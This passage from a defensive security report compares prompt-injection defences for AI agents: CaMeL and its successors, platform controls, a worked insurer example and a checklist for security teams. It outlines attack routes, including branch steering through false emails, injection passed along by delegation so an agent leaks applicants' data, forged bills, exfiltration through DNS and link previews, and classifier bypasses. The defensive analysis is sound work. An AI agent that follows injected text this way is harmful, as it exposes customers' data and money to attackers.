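CaMeL stopped nearly all attacks in two sets of tests. In Ma and colleagues' main tests, adapted attacks succeeded between 0% and 1.8% of the time, depending on the model. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a rival design, reports that none of 629 attacks on CaMeL succeeded.

CaMeL made agents much less useful. In the SecureClaw comparison, CaMeL completed 29 of 97 harmless tasks, while the rival completed 59. In Ma and colleagues' tests, CaMeL completed between 26% and 53%. Tallam and Miller give a higher figure of 67% for CaMeL's original evaluation, but their reference leads to an unrelated paper.

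Much of the drop in completed tasks comes from CaMeL's policies. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reran CaMeL on AgentDojo's banking tasks with two models. With the policies off, CaMeL completed 67% of harmless tasks with one model and 71% with the other, but some attacks got through. With the policies on, it blocked every attack in the runs that finished, but completed only 37.5% of harmless tasks with either model.

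CaMeL has particular trouble with two kinds of task. If a user asks it to pay the bill in a file, the payee and amount come from an untrusted source, so a strict policy blocks the payment. If a user asks it to follow the instructions in a file, the planning model can't know what steps to plan. In the rerun without policies, the model wrote a program that could carry out whichever instruction the file contained, and two attacks succeeded by using that program.

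CaMeL also leaves some attacks open. It treats the user's requests as trusted, so it doesn't stop a dishonest employee from asking for data. Outside text can influence which branch of a plan runs. For example, the insurer's plan might pay a claim if the invoice has arrived and request the invoice if it hasn't. An email falsely stating that the invoice has arrived could then lead to the payment. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), which adapts CaMeL to agents that operate a computer screen, calls this attack "branch steering" and reports that extra defences didn't remove it completely.

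Running two models takes longer than running one. Tallam and Miller estimate that reading ten emails could take more than ten seconds. Someone also has to write and maintain a policy for every tool.

### Successors to CaMeL

In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) found that CaMeL's protection can fail when agents delegate work. In their test, one agent read a database containing hostile text, and a coordinating agent included that text in its request to a third. Although each agent used CaMeL, the third treated the request as coming from its user and emailed job applicants' details to an outsider. Costello's ServiceNow attack used delegation in a similar way.

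The proposed fix, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and outside data to the next agent separately, and the interpreter keeps the data out of the instructions. On a version of AgentDojo with several agents, average attack success across five models was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. The test used fixed attacks, and one of the models, GPT-5.5, resisted all of them without any defence. The 0.0% result is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, although the explanation of the failure is convincing.

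In another set of tests, giving each agent CaMeL reduced task completion by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by only 13.4 for the two strongest models. Multi-CaMeL reduced the strongest models' completion by less than one further point. Better planning models may therefore make the design more practical. But Peters-Gill and colleagues ran these tests without data policies, so the results don't show that better models also reduce the losses caused by policies.

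Other researchers have tried to reduce those losses:

- **Looser policies.** *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) compared two policies that track where data comes from. The agent completed 33.2% of harmless tasks under the stricter policy and 62.5% under the other, while attack success rose only from 0.6% to 0.9%.
- **Exceptions made in advance.** The LLMbda study's own agent, Randori, lets the planning model approve particular uses of outside data before anyone reads that data. It completed 65% to 75% of the harmless banking tasks, and 2 of 1,296 attacks succeeded. In both cases the attacker had replaced a bill with a false one, which the agent paid as the user had asked. Labels show where a bill came from, but they can't show whether it is genuine.
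- **Earlier checks.** Nikolaou and colleagues' CaMeLoT checks the whole plan before any tool runs, so the planning model can repair a forbidden step before the agent has done half the work.
- **No separate planner.** *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) describes TACIT, which uses a programming language's own checks to control where data can go. It completed about as many tasks as CaMeL and stopped all but one injection, which only made the agent quote a hotel review.

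These results come from benchmarks, so they don't show how the designs would perform in a company's working agents. A company can use the main idea without adopting CaMeL. If developers write the steps of a routine task in ordinary code and use the model only to extract a claim number from an email, injected text can change the number but can't add a step.

### What the platforms offer now

Providers' documentation and statements show that customers still have to choose or configure many of the strongest controls:

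| Platform | Control | Default | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Copilot Studio | Block on makers' stored credentials | Off | Everything the user can access; it also breaks unattended agents |
| Microsoft Copilot Studio | Fixed values for a workflow's inputs | The model fills them in | Misuse within the fixed values |
| Salesforce Agentforce | Trusted URLs | Enforced since September 2025 | Email and other approved tools |
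| Salesforce Agentforce | Confirmation before an agent sends email | On, according to Salesforce | Custom actions, which need their own setting |
| Amazon Bedrock AgentCore | Policy check on tool calls at the gateway | The customer writes the policies | Whatever the policies allow, and tools outside the gateway |
| Amazon Bedrock AgentCore | Private network for the code interpreter | The customer chooses the network | Domain-name lookups, unless the customer adds a filter |
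| Google Agent Runtime | Separate identity for each agent | A shared account, as of August 2026 | Everything the customer grants that identity |

Of these defences, the AgentCore policy check is the closest to CaMeL's last step, because ordinary software checks each tool call before it runs. It would suit an agent with a few well-defined tools.

### The insurer's agent, one defence at a time

At the start, anyone can email the insurer's agent, which can query every customer's record and send mail to any address.

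The insurer could first switch to a more resistant model and turn on a classifier. This would stop many crude injections without a redesign. An attacker who kept rewording the email might still succeed, and one success could expose any customer's record.

Next, the insurer could let only emails from existing customers' addresses start the agent, and have staff answer everyone else. A dishonest customer could still attack it, and so could someone who had broken into a customer's mailbox or forged a customer's address.

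Narrowing the lookup would make the biggest difference. Ordinary software would match the sender's address to a customer and return only the status of that customer's claim and a list of missing documents. An injected instruction could then not reach other customers' claims. An attacker who forged a customer's address could still make the agent look up that customer's claim and, with an injected instruction, send the answer elsewhere.

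The insurer could keep the data from the forger by having the software send every reply to the address in the customer's record. The forger could still make the agent send the real customer a false request for payment under the insurer's name. A fixed reply template without free text or links would prevent that. The forger could then do little more than trigger accurate emails the customer hadn't asked for.

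Giving the agent a separate account that can read only a claim's status and which documents are missing would limit the damage if the lookup had a flaw or someone stole the agent's credentials. An attacker might still get the status of every claim, but not medical reports or bank details.

The agent doesn't need a tool for changing bank details. If the insurer wanted it to prepare such changes, an employee could phone the customer on the number already on file before approving them. An attacker would then have to deceive the employee as well. Monitoring could block a sender who caused an unusual number of lookups, but a patient attacker could stay below the limit.

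With all these defences in place, the agent would follow nearly fixed steps, and the model would only work out what the customer was asking. The agent couldn't explain a complicated refusal or deal with an unusual complaint, so the insurer's staff would have to answer those emails, but a successful injection would gain the attacker very little.

### Where a small security team should start

1. **Find every agent and the credentials it holds.** Switch off unused agents, require a login for internal ones, and accept suppliers' tokens only from the suppliers' own network addresses where possible. That last rule would have blocked the Drift intruder's logins at Cloudflare.
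2. **Narrow the tools and accounts of agents that read strangers' text.** Adapted attacks succeeded 7.7% of the time against Progent's tool restrictions in Ma and colleagues' test with GPT-4o-mini, compared with 15% to 33% against the filters in the table.
3. **Restrict where those agents can send data.** Include email, pictures, link previews and domain-name lookups, since researchers have got data out through each of them.
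4. **Limit who can change agents or run commands in them, and install the updates that providers leave to customers.** A more resistant model wouldn't stop the attacks that XM Cyber and BeyondTrust described.
5. **Require approval for a few serious actions.** Start with payments, changes to bank details and messages to new addresses. A confirmation step would have given the employee in the PipeLeak test a chance to stop the theft.
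6. **Use a resistant model, and turn on the classifier and the logs.** These take little effort and stop or reveal some attacks. They come last because Nasr and colleagues broke most of the classifiers they tested more than 90% of the time, and because logs usually help only after the data has gone.
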